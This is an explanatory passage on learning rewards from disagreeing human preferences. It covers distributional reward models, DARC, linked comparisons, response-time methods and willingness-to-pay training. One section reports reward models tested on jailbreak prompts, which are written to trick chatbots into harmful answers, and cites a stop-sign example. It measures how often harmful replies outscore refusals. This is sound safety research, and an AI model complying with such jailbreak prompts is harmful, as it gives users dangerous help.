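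The *categorical* model outputs a histogram. It gives each response a probability $p_i$ for each of ten evenly spaced utilities $u_1 < \dots < u_{10}$, and it predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{i>j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b) + \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

The formula depends only on the order of the ten utilities. If the top value were 2 instead of 1, the model would fit the same choices equally well, but the average utility of every response that sometimes reaches the top would rise. So the even spacing is an assumption about how strongly people feel, and we can't test it using the choices.

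Both formulas also draw the two utilities independently, as if comparing one random person's utility for $a$ with another random person's utility for $b$, although in reality one person judges both responses. Suppose half the people have utilities of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and the other half have 11 for $a$ and 10 for $b$. Everyone picks $a$, but independent draws from the true distributions would predict that only 75% do. To match the choices, the model has to narrow both distributions until they hardly overlap, so it misses the gap of 10 between the two halves of the population.

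Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution. The mean-and-variance model needs at least four responses to a prompt, compared in every pair, to have as many choice shares as unknowns. Three responses have three means and three standard deviations. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, which leaves four numbers to determine from three shares. Four responses give six unknowns and six shares. Preference datasets often have two responses per prompt, so the network has to infer most of the spread from similar prompts.

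### A synthetic test

In the simplest experiment, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and $z$ is a coin toss. An option $a$ below 0.8 always has utility $a$. An option $a$ at 0.8 or above has utility $2a$ or 0, depending on the toss, so its average utility is still $a$. The standard reward model closely followed the Borda scores, which rank the options at 0.9 and 0.4 equally. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

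This test suits the method. Only 4% of pairs have two options that vary, so the assumption of independent draws rarely matters. The choices also show that the options above 0.8 are risky, but not how much is at stake.

### Mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

The main experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and honesty and others by harmlessness. The criterion was the hidden context, but it could be predicted from the prompt because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

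They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The *jailbreak rate* is the share of pairs in which the harmful response got the higher score. The risk-averse versions score each response by the 1% quantile of its utility distribution, the value its utility falls below only 1% of the time.

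| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
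| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring by a low quantile, but both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by the mean. In one example, a user asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal but also a higher variance, so its low quantile was lower.

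With the quantile, the categorical model failed on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance model failed on 38, a much less convincing improvement. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on any of these rewards, so the failure counts show what each reward would encourage, not how often a finished chatbot would misbehave.

The theory doesn't guarantee this result. If half the labels follow each criterion, then between a helpful but harmful answer and a safe refusal, each is chosen half the time. That pair alone doesn't show which has the larger spread, so the network must have learned the difference from other comparisons.

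Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset. Their $r^2$ is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. The mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixing, but they gave very different values for the same data, so $r^2$ is better for comparing datasets under one model than for stating how much disagreement there is.

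### What produces the spread

In the jailbreak experiment, the researchers knew the cause of the disagreement because they had created it. Disagreement in ordinary feedback can have several causes. People may hold stable, opposed preferences, choose inconsistently, or be unsure which response is better. They may also see no difference and pick one only because the form requires an answer.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which of these causes the data can distinguish. They assume that a person asked to compare two responses may prefer either one or have no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and responses the person finds impossible to compare. A forced choice turns the lack of a preference into a coin toss. Count a preference for the first response as +1, a preference for the second as −1 and no preference as 0. Three quantities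 then describe the population:

- $\mu$, the average answer, shows which response people favour overall.
- $\tau$, the variance between people's own average answers, measures *stable disagreement*.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers with no strict preference.

Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two can take any values that satisfy $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$. If 60% of choices go to the warm reply and 40% to the blunt one, $\mu$ is 0.2. The shared slight preference and the fixed 60–40 split described earlier both fit, and so does a population in which most people have no preference:

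| Population | Stable disagreement $\tau$ | No preference $\alpha$ | People who contradict themselves when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the warm reply 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| 60% always pick warm, 40% always pick blunt | 0.96 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% always pick warm, 80% have no preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 40% |

The last column shows how to separate stable disagreement from the rest. In all three populations, two different people disagree 48% of the time. Subtracting the rate at which people contradict themselves and doubling the result gives $\tau$. Letting people abstain measures $\alpha$ directly. Determining all three quantities requires both repeated answers from the same people and abstentions.

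Saravanan and colleagues suggest that developers average out random inconsistency, while stable disagreement may call for personalised responses and a lack of preference may call for asking the user what they want. In simulations where all three situations produced the same pattern of forced choices, a rule that used only those choices did little better than guessing, while one that also used repeated answers and abstentions reliably found the right action. However, the simulated data followed the theory's assumptions. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would exaggerate stable disagreement. People with no preference may also favour the longer reply instead of picking at random, which would make even $\mu$ misleading.

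Stable disagreement doesn't always come from a difference in values, either. Two annotators may consistently read the instructions differently, or one may keep making the same factual mistake. Uncertainty is especially hard to classify because a person who can't tell which reply would help may waver, abstain or settle on a rule of thumb, and each reaction changes a different one of the three quantities.

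With only anonymous choices, distributional preference learning can't distinguish these causes. A reply that half the people love and half hate wins about half its comparisons with ordinary replies. So does a reply so technical that everyone has to guess. Both get a wide distribution, so scoring replies by a low quantile penalises both, even though nobody hates the technical one.

### What each use of the distribution assumes

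Even if a developer knew that the spread came entirely from differences between people, the ways they could use it would depend on how those people's utilities compare.

| Use of the distribution | Comparison between people |
|---|---|
| Score by the mean | Common units |
| Score by a low quantile across people | Comparable levels |
| Score by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | Common units and comparable levels |
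| Flag responses on which people make conflicting choices | None |

A low quantile across people is close to maximin and needs comparable levels for the same reason. In the college example, it would favour mentioning the grants if the students who missed out on them ended up worse off than anyone else. The choices can't establish whether that happened, because they show only that most users prefer to leave the grants out.

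The fitted spread has the same problem, even when it serves only as a warning. Ines's utilities for the warm and blunt replies were 3 and 1, and Tom's were 4 and 5. The blunt reply looks more divisive because their utilities for it are 4 apart, compared with 1 for the warm reply. Lowering both of Tom's numbers by 10 changes none of his choices, but the gaps become 9 for the warm reply and 6 for the blunt one, so the warm reply looks more divisive. A flag based on conflicting choices avoids this problem because it uses only how often people choose differently. Repeated answers make the flag more informative without requiring a common scale.

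Assuming a normal distribution can also misrepresent the people who are worst off. If half the people have a utility of 0 for a response and half have 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the 1% quantile of the fitted curve is about −1.3, even though nobody's utility is below 0. A score based on that quantile reflects the assumed shape of the curve more than anyone's utility.

### DARC: using disagreement to choose a response

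A developer can also leave the trained model alone and take disagreement into account when it answers. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, do this by generating several candidate responses to a prompt, collecting several scores for each, and selecting the candidate with the highest *entropic value*:

$$V_\beta(y) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta R_i(y)}\right)$$

Here $R_i(y)$ is the $i$-th score for candidate $y$, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the earlier uses of the symbol, sets the degree of caution. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the result is the ordinary average. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the lowest score. For moderate spreads, it is roughly the average minus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

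Suppose five people rate one response 8 each, while another response gets four 10s and a 4. The averages are 8 and 8.8, but with $\beta = 1$ the entropic values are 8 and 5.6, so DARC picks the response that everyone rates 8. The same values come from a worst-case calculation in which an adversary shifts weight towards the unhappy raters, with a KL divergence penalty for moving away from equal weights. For the second response, the person who gave the 4 ends up with 99% of the weight.

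One of DARC's two variants excludes candidates whose average exceeds their entropic value by more than a set amount. The other, DARC-ε, picks the candidate with the smallest standard deviation among those whose entropic value is close to the best.

DARC's choice depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing the ratings in the example by 10 while leaving $\beta$ at 1 changes the entropic values to 0.80 and 0.85, so DARC picks the other response. A developer with a single source of scores can adjust $\beta$ to suit its scale. But DARC can also combine several reward models, whose scores have different zeros and units. Without rescaling, a model with unusually low scores would dominate the cautious combination because of its arbitrary zero point. DARC therefore standardizes each reward model's scores for a prompt's candidates by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.

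Rescaling makes the scores compatible by assuming that the choice between candidates matters equally under every reward model on every prompt. If one model gives all the candidates nearly equal scores and another gives one of them a very low score, both sets of scores end up with the same spread. This may be a reasonable way to protect against errors in any one reward model. But if each model represented a group of people, rescaling would require the substantive assumption that the groups always care equally about the choice.

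Zou and colleagues don't rescale human ratings. Five people rate each response from 0 to 10, and the calculation treats one person's 4 as equal to another's. They point out that adding a constant to every score leaves DARC's choice unchanged, but this applies only when all raters share the constant. A rater who scores everything three points lower than the others do can have much more influence on the result.

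Collecting several human ratings for every candidate is usually too expensive, so DARC's cheaper version has one reward model score each candidate and several rewordings of it. The spread of these scores measures how sensitive the reward model is to wording, but it also tracks human disagreement to some extent. The rank correlation between spread and disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after adjusting for length and average reward. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the largest spread, compared with 20 expected by chance. Zou and colleagues therefore describe the spread as a screening signal, not a calibrated estimate.

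DARC was tested on responses from small open models, using human ratings that were not used to select them. The baseline, which picked the candidate with the highest estimated average, had a mean rating of 7.56 and a standard deviation between raters of 0.67. DARC-ε had a mean of 8.08 and a standard deviation of 0.55. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, DARC-ε raised the mean from 7.62 to 8.34 and reduced the standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.65. Part of that reduction is probably a selection effect, because these were the prompts where raters disagreed most about the baseline's responses.

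The higher average is surprising for a rule that accepts a lower estimated average in return for agreement. It suggests that the estimates were unreliable and often too high for responses with widely varying scores. Zou and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect this, since the average of widely varying scores is harder to estimate from a small sample. Some of DARC's benefit may therefore come from avoiding mistakes about what people like on average, which would be useful even if nobody disagreed.

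## Collecting more than one choice from each person

Asking annotators the same question twice can show whether their disagreement is stable, unless they remember their first answer and repeat it. A developer can avoid this problem by asking each person about two different prompts and recording that the same person gave both answers. The record needn't identify them.

Suppose one prompt comes from the nervous speaker and the other from a student who has just failed an exam. Each prompt has a warm reply and a blunt one. In one population, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In the other, half the people prefer warm replies, half prefer blunt ones, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time.

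| Population | Warm both times | Blunt both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Split between warm and blunt | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Each prompt on its own produces a 50–50 split in both populations. The populations differ in their pairs of answers, because people with a stable preference tend to give the same kind of answer twice. But other habits can also link a person's answers. For example, if the warm reply always appeared on the left, annotators who usually clicked on the left would produce the same correlation.

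### Two comparisons per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, worked out how much a developer can learn from such links. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with the same weights for every prompt, and that people always pick the response with the higher utility. They extend the results for linked comparisons to noisy choices. They also assume the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any desired combination of features. A person's list of weights is their *type*, and the aim is to learn how types are distributed in the population.

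One comparison per person is enough to find the average type, and so to rank responses by average utility. Suppose the developer picks the feature differences at random and, for each answer, draws an arrow from the rejected response to the chosen one. By symmetry, the average of the arrows that a person of a given type could produce points in the direction of that type. The average arrow over the population therefore points in the direction of the average type.

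This is consistent with the earlier finding that anonymous choices can't determine average utility, because Ge and colleagues give every type a length of 1. They do this because choices without noise don't reveal a type's length. Suppose Ines cares only about warmth and Tom only about brevity, so their types are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If response $a$ is one unit warmer than $b$ and half a unit less brief, Ines gains 1 from $a$ and Tom loses 0.5, so $a$ has the higher average utility. With a type of (0, 10), Tom would make the same choices but lose 5, and $b$ would have the higher average.

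Even with this assumption, one comparison per person can't show how much people differ. If half the population has one type and the other half has its exact opposite, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever the type is. Reversing everyone's preferences reverses every answer, so single answers can reveal only properties of the population that also reverse, such as the average type. The spread of types stays the same. With two answers from each person, we can write each answer as +1 or −1 and multiply them, and the product stays the same when that person's preferences reverse. Ge and colleagues use such products to prove that two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of types.

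The number of people a developer needs to survey depends on what the developer wants to know. With $d$ features, the number needed to estimate the average type grows in proportion to $d$. For a property such as skewness, which involves products of three weights, the proven upper bound grows roughly as $d^2$ if each person answers three questions, but as $d^{11}$ if each answers only two. Because these are upper bounds, a better method might need far fewer people.

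Once a developer knows the distribution, they can pick responses using rules that account for inequality, such as the average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. These rules need utility levels that can be compared between people. The linear model makes them comparable by assuming that a response whose features are all zero has zero utility for everyone. Measuring the features from a different starting point could therefore change which response has the smallest spread in utility, even though everyone's choices would stay the same.

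Ge and colleagues also show that one graded answer per person can replace the two comparisons. The person says whether the first response is better by more than a fixed amount, and almost any amount works. However, this method requires "much better" to mean the same amount for everyone.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies linked answers with noisy choices. Ternary preferences cover three responses at once, so they link several comparisons by the same person. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary, if utilities are weighted sums of features and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response an egalitarian rule should prefer, but two are enough to identify the distribution of types under mild conditions.

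### Picking the best of three

A developer can also obtain linked comparisons by showing each person three responses and asking which is best. Each choice gives two comparisons from the same person, who prefers the chosen response to each of the others.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) explains the benefit of collecting more than one choice from each person with an old puzzle about buses. Half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer company A's red buses to company B's. The extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options predicts that two thirds of travellers will choose a red bus when all three are available, but only half would, because the other half still prefer blue.

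Two populations can make the same pairwise choices but have different favourites. Suppose people compare a blunt reply and two paraphrases of a warm one, and split 50–50 on every pair. If a person's utilities for the three replies are unrelated, each reply is the favourite of a third of the population. If the utilities for the two paraphrases rise and fall together, the blunt reply is the favourite of about half the population and each paraphrase is the favourite of about a quarter.

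Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which each response has a mean utility and the utilities of different responses can be correlated. They prove that when there are at least three responses, infinitely many such distributions always fit the same pairwise choices. Adding best-of-three choices determines the distribution, except for its scale and any amount added equally to all of a person's utilities.

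The extra choices help because they show how common each complete ranking is. Everyone who prefers $b$ to $c$ either likes $b$ best of the three or ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$. The share of people with the ranking $a$, $b$, $c$ is therefore the share who prefer $b$ to $c$ minus the share who pick $b$ from all three. The shares of the six possible rankings determine the means and correlations for three responses, and overlapping sets of three extend the result to any number of responses.

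Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten wouldn't change their choice from any set, so choices alone don't show how strong their preferences are. Assuming a normal distribution makes up for this by fixing how common strong preferences are relative to mild ones. If people who liked one reply also tended to feel more strongly about everything, the true distribution might not be normal, and the estimated averages could be wrong. The method also sets each person's average utility over the responses to zero, so it can't show who is better off.

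### Why the usual rules gain nothing

Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound on distortion to people who each make two or more comparisons, but the extended bound covers only certain rules, so it doesn't rule out lower distortion with others. For a rule to be covered, if one of $m$ responses loses to every other by majority, the rule must pick that response with a probability of at most $1/m$. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

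In the population behind the bound, with $\beta = 5$ as in the earlier example, every pair splits 50–50, even though the special response, which about 2.5% of people love, has the highest average utility. If each person compares the special response with two others, with independent noise in each choice, 25.6% pick it both times, compared with 25% for an ordinary response. With ten comparisons per person, 2.4% pick the special response every time, while only 0.1% always pick a given ordinary one. A rule that looked for repeated picks by the same person could find the special response.

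If slightly fewer people loved the special response, it would lose a majority vote against every other response. A rule that meets the condition would then have to avoid it, even though it would still have the highest average utility. Linked answers can therefore improve on the bound only if the developer is willing to use them to override majorities. Standard training with free scores can't use linked answers this way, because it counts only the wins for each pair and ignores which answers came from the same person.

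### Labels that say who answered

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer could train one policy to maximize the average reward across several types of user. They chose the average because people's choices don't determine the zero point of each type's rewards. Many sets of rewards therefore fit the same choices, and only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking for all of those sets.

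Unlike the Borda score, the average doesn't depend on which responses the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues tested how much this matters on 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, treating each political group as a type. Changing how often the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions.

They also prove that anonymous comparisons can't determine the ranking by average reward, whether choices depend on rewards through the Bradley–Terry formula or any other continuous relation. It's also impossible to learn from anonymous data how much rewards vary between types, at least with methods that minimise an average error over the data, as nearly all training does.

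Linking two answers from the same person makes an approximate correction possible. Standard training treats the share of people who choose a response as if it came from a single person with the average preference. Shirali and colleagues use a better approximation:

$$P(a \succ b) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in reward between $a$ and $b$, $V$ is the variance of that difference across people, and $\sigma''$ measures the curvature of the logistic function. To estimate $V$, they train a model to predict both of a person's answers together.

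Suppose half the people favour $a$ by 2 points and half are indifferent, so the true average is 1. About 69% of choices go to $a$, which standard training turns into a lead of 0.80. The correction raises this to about 1.01, but it accounts only for the spread of preferences, not their skew. The two mirror-image populations described earlier have opposite average preferences, but both split 50–50 and have the same variance, so the corrected method would still estimate a tie for each.

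A developer with more resources could have every type label every pair and then, as Shirali and colleagues do, train only on the pairs where all the types agree. In the same example, both types pick $a$ with probability 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, and both pick $b$ with probability 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. The natural logarithm of the ratio, about 7.4, is 2, which is the sum of the two types' differences. Dividing this by the number of types gives exactly the average difference, 1.

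This method discards half the pairs in the example, and the share grows with the number of types. If ten types were all indifferent, they would agree on only 0.2% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods such as DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any such training objective that reliably finds the right policy has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the result to relabel the data. This uses every label but requires training and storing many models.

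In a test with Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, the researchers simulated three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Training only on pairs where all three types agreed raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and that of policies trained with DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers drew new simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so these gains don't account for the effect of discarding real labels.

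A real developer would first have to find out what types there are, perhaps with a questionnaire. Chidambaram and co-authors instead infer the types while training a policy for each, then combine the policies with a rule that limits the largest regret of any type. Shirali and colleagues object that this method adds considerable complexity, lacks guarantees and needs further assumptions to identify the types.

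Knowing everyone's type still wouldn't give us a common unit for measuring rewards across types. If types differ in their consistency $\beta_i$, the logarithm in the unanimity method adds up each type's difference in reward multiplied by its consistency, so less consistent types get less weight.

### Response time as a measure of strength

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate average utility from a single anonymous choice per person. They argue that response time measures how strong a preference is, which rankings don't, and that it could provide a way around Arrow's theorem.

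Their method relies on the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists and neuroscientists widely use to explain choices between two options. As a person thinks, the balance of evidence starts at zero and moves up and down at random, while drifting towards the better option at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in utility. The person picks the first option when the balance reaches $b$ and the second when it reaches $-b$. A more cautious person has a larger $b$. If we ignore how long the choice takes, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the probability of picking the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$.

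| Difference in utility $v$, with $b = 1$ | Chance of picking the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change but the average response time almost halves. Response times can therefore distinguish between strong preferences that lead to nearly the same choices.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time and multiply it by +1 or −1, depending on the choice. When $b$ is 1, the weight is 3 for an answer after 0.25 units of time, 1 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after a full unit. They prove that a person's weighted answers average to exactly $v$, whatever $v$ is. Averaging the weighted answers over a population therefore gives the average difference in utility, even if everyone answers only once. To estimate $b$, they use the very fastest answers, whose frequency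 depends mainly on $b$ rather than on people's preferences. If the model is right, the distortion falls to 1 with unlimited data.

In simulations that followed the model, the method's error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of a standard fit levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger one later. The target was the average weight that the participants gave to money and to delay. With 5,000 choices, the direction estimated from response times was about 3.6° from the target, compared with about 6.5° for the standard fit, a real improvement on a fit that was already close. The target came from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to each participant's choices on a common noise scale, so the test can't show whether that scale is right.

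Standard preference datasets don't include response times, though recording them would take little effort. Response times may be harder to interpret for chatbot replies than for sums of money, because a slow answer may be due to a long reply or a slow reader rather than a weak preference. An extended version of the model allows for time spent on things other than deciding, but this time would also vary between annotators.

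The larger difficulty is that the method assumes the same caution $b$ for everyone, which Echenique and colleagues describe as equivalent to a common noise scale. They acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. Suppose half the population is hasty ($b = 1$) and half is careful ($b = 2$). With enough data, the estimate of $b$ settles near 1, because almost all the fastest answers come from the hasty half. A careful person with a true difference of 1 takes longer to answer, so the method estimates the difference at only about 0.14. Fitting the choices alone, again with $b = 1$, gives an overestimate of 2, because careful people choose more consistently.

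These errors can change which reply wins. If the careful half favour one reply by 1 and the hasty half favour the other by 0.5, the first reply is better by 0.25 on average. But the estimate from response times would put the second ahead by about 0.18.

Measuring each person's caution separately would correct this error but wouldn't establish a common unit. If Tom's utilities, the random movement in his evidence and his threshold $b$ were all ten times as large, he would make the same choices in the same time. A developer who asked Tom unlimited questions and timed every answer could learn how his preferences differ from Ines's and how large each is relative to his others. To add his utilities to hers, the developer would still have to assume something about how noise or caution compares between them.

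## Asking what an improvement is worth in money

Choices and response times don't supply a common unit, so a developer might use an outside one, such as money. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to get the response they preferred instead of the other one. Economists call this amount *willingness to pay* and have long used it to measure how much people value things.

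### Trade-offs between prompts

Developers choose between whole models, and one model is rarely better on every prompt. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B writes slightly more polished answers to two other prompts. Counting wins favours B by two to one. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A is far better overall.

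Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always make such trade-offs correctly if it learns only which response to each prompt is better. However many comparisons it has, it will pick the wrong model for some preference and some set of available models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A is better on a medical question and model B is better on a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers A, while another cares more about the poem and prefers B. Both agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would produce identical data. The algorithm therefore has to pick the same model for both developers, which is wrong for one of them.

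Rankings would be enough if the developer could train a model that gave the best response to every prompt. This is rarely possible, because prompts share the model's parameters and a penalty limits how much training can change the model. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, loss fell on average but rose on 27% of them.

The theorem assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. Noisy choices contain some information about how strongly people prefer a response, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it is reliable. Nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, although the dangerous advice matters far more. Each pair of responses also usually gets only one label, which doesn't show how often people would choose one response over the other.

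Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preference in the theorem as belonging to one person, the developer, and say explicitly that they aren't trying to aggregate preferences across people. But the proof also works with two people in place of the two prompts, for example if Ines prefers A and Tom prefers B. Payments can settle the developer's trade-offs if a dollar is worth the same to the developer on every prompt. They can settle the conflict between Ines and Tom only if a dollar is also worth the same to both of them.

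### Collecting payments and training on them

Five annotators, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They placed the better response on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though they never actually paid. The annotators estimated that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

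If $w$ is the payment for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\sum \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where the sum covers all the judgments. Whitfill and Slocum also apply this squared error to DPO and call the result cardinal DPO.

The formula can rank responses differently from the standard fit when people disagree. Suppose 60 people would each pay 1 dollar for the warm reply to the nervous speaker and 40 would each pay 5 dollars for the blunt one. The standard fit ranks the warm reply higher because more people prefer it. The formula's squared error is smallest when the difference in scores equals the average payment, which favours the blunt reply by (200 − 60)/100 = 1.40 dollars. If everyone judges every pair and each person's payments are consistent, the differences in scores match the average payments for all pairs. Adding another response to the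 sample then can't change the order of the existing ones, although it can with Borda scores.

### Three tests

The most direct test compared pairs of imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators judged each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO, using only their choices, favoured the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases, compared with 90.3% for cardinal DPO, which used their payments. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the reported success rates imply that the annotator was indifferent in 12 of these. In the other 36, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

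This is good evidence that people's payments reflect how much they care about different prompts. The study doesn't test comparisons between people, because each annotator's payments were used to predict only that annotator's own overall judgment. The advantage may also be somewhat inflated, since Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results.

The next experiment used simulated preferences to train Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. A separate reward model scored pairs of responses. DPO used only which response scored higher, while cardinal DPO also used the size of the difference. On the same reward model's scores, cardinal DPO improved on the starting model by about 50% more than DPO did. It had improved more after 2,000 training steps than DPO had after 14,000. Knowing the strength of a preference clearly helps when a single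 judge reports it without error, but the payments people state are much noisier.

The last experiment repeated the training with the annotators' real judgments. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the response that people preferred, in pairs not used for training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated how important each improvement was and classified it as substance or style. The last row shows how often the trained models beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

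| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As expected, Cardinal DPO was less accurate on style but more accurate on improvements that people would pay more for. Whether this tradeoff is good depends on what the developer needs. Developers now use human preferences mainly for tone and manner, where Cardinal DPO did worse.

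The Arena-Hard result is 55% more wins, but that is only two more per hundred contests, and both models lost the great majority. Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for this experiment. They say benchmark scores can't be tested for statistical significance, but repeating the training would have shown how much the scores vary by chance. The overall accuracies are also close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a much weaker penalty, cardinal DPO reached 65% against 50% for DPO, while with a stronger one both fell to 34%. At every setting, cardinal DPO did at least as well as DPO on all pairs and better on the weighted measures. So the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable in this small model, but its size doesn't, and scores this low are weak evidence about stronger models.

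### What a dollar is worth to different people

If an extra dollar adds $m_i$ to person $i$'s utility, and a response would raise that utility by $\Delta u_i$, the person will pay up to

$$w_i = \frac{\Delta u_i}{m_i}$$

This holds only if utility is linear in money, as Whitfill and Slocum assume, meaning that an extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility however much that person already has. The assumption is nearly true for payments of a few dollars, but it fails for a reply that could prevent a death, because nobody can pay more than they have. Correcting medical errors is therefore among the hardest improvements to price, even though such errors make the best case for measuring strength of preference.

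Even when each person's utility is linear in money, adding up payments gives person $i$ a weight of $1/m_i$. Suppose Ines has 100,000 dollars, Tom has 10,000, and each person's utility from money is the logarithm of their wealth. For the same small gain in utility, Ines would pay 10 dollars and Tom would pay 1. Her preference would outweigh those of nine people in Tom's position, even though each of them has as much to gain from a good reply as she does.

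A developer could correct for differences in wealth by dividing each payment by the person's wealth. That works if everyone gets utility from money in the same way. But two people with equal wealth may value a dollar differently, perhaps because one has expensive medical needs. The correction replaces the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everybody with the assumption that it is worth the same to people with equal wealth, and the developer can't test either assumption from the payments.

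### Stated and real payments

People tend to say they would pay more than they really do, which is called *hypothetical bias*. Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared stated and actual payments in 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, but a few very high ratios, the largest about 25, raised the mean to 2.60. Whitfill and Slocum cite this analysis to support using stated payments, though the median supports this better than the mean does.

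If everyone overstated every payment by the same percentage, the ranking of responses wouldn't change. But Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount. Their model predicts almost no bias when the stated value is 10 dollars, but at 32.50 dollars it predicts that people state twice what they would really pay. Suppose the same pattern held for individual answers, and one person offered 32.50 dollars for the warm reply while two people offered 10 each for the blunt one. The warm reply would win 32.50 to 20 on stated values but lose 16.25 to 20 on real payments.

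*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller average bias of 21% across 77 studies of private goods. When researchers asked directly for an amount, the predicted bias was 9% for everyday goods but 28% for specialty goods, which take more effort to evaluate. Inferring the amount from people's choices among products with different prices, a method many researchers recommend, produced a larger bias than asking directly.

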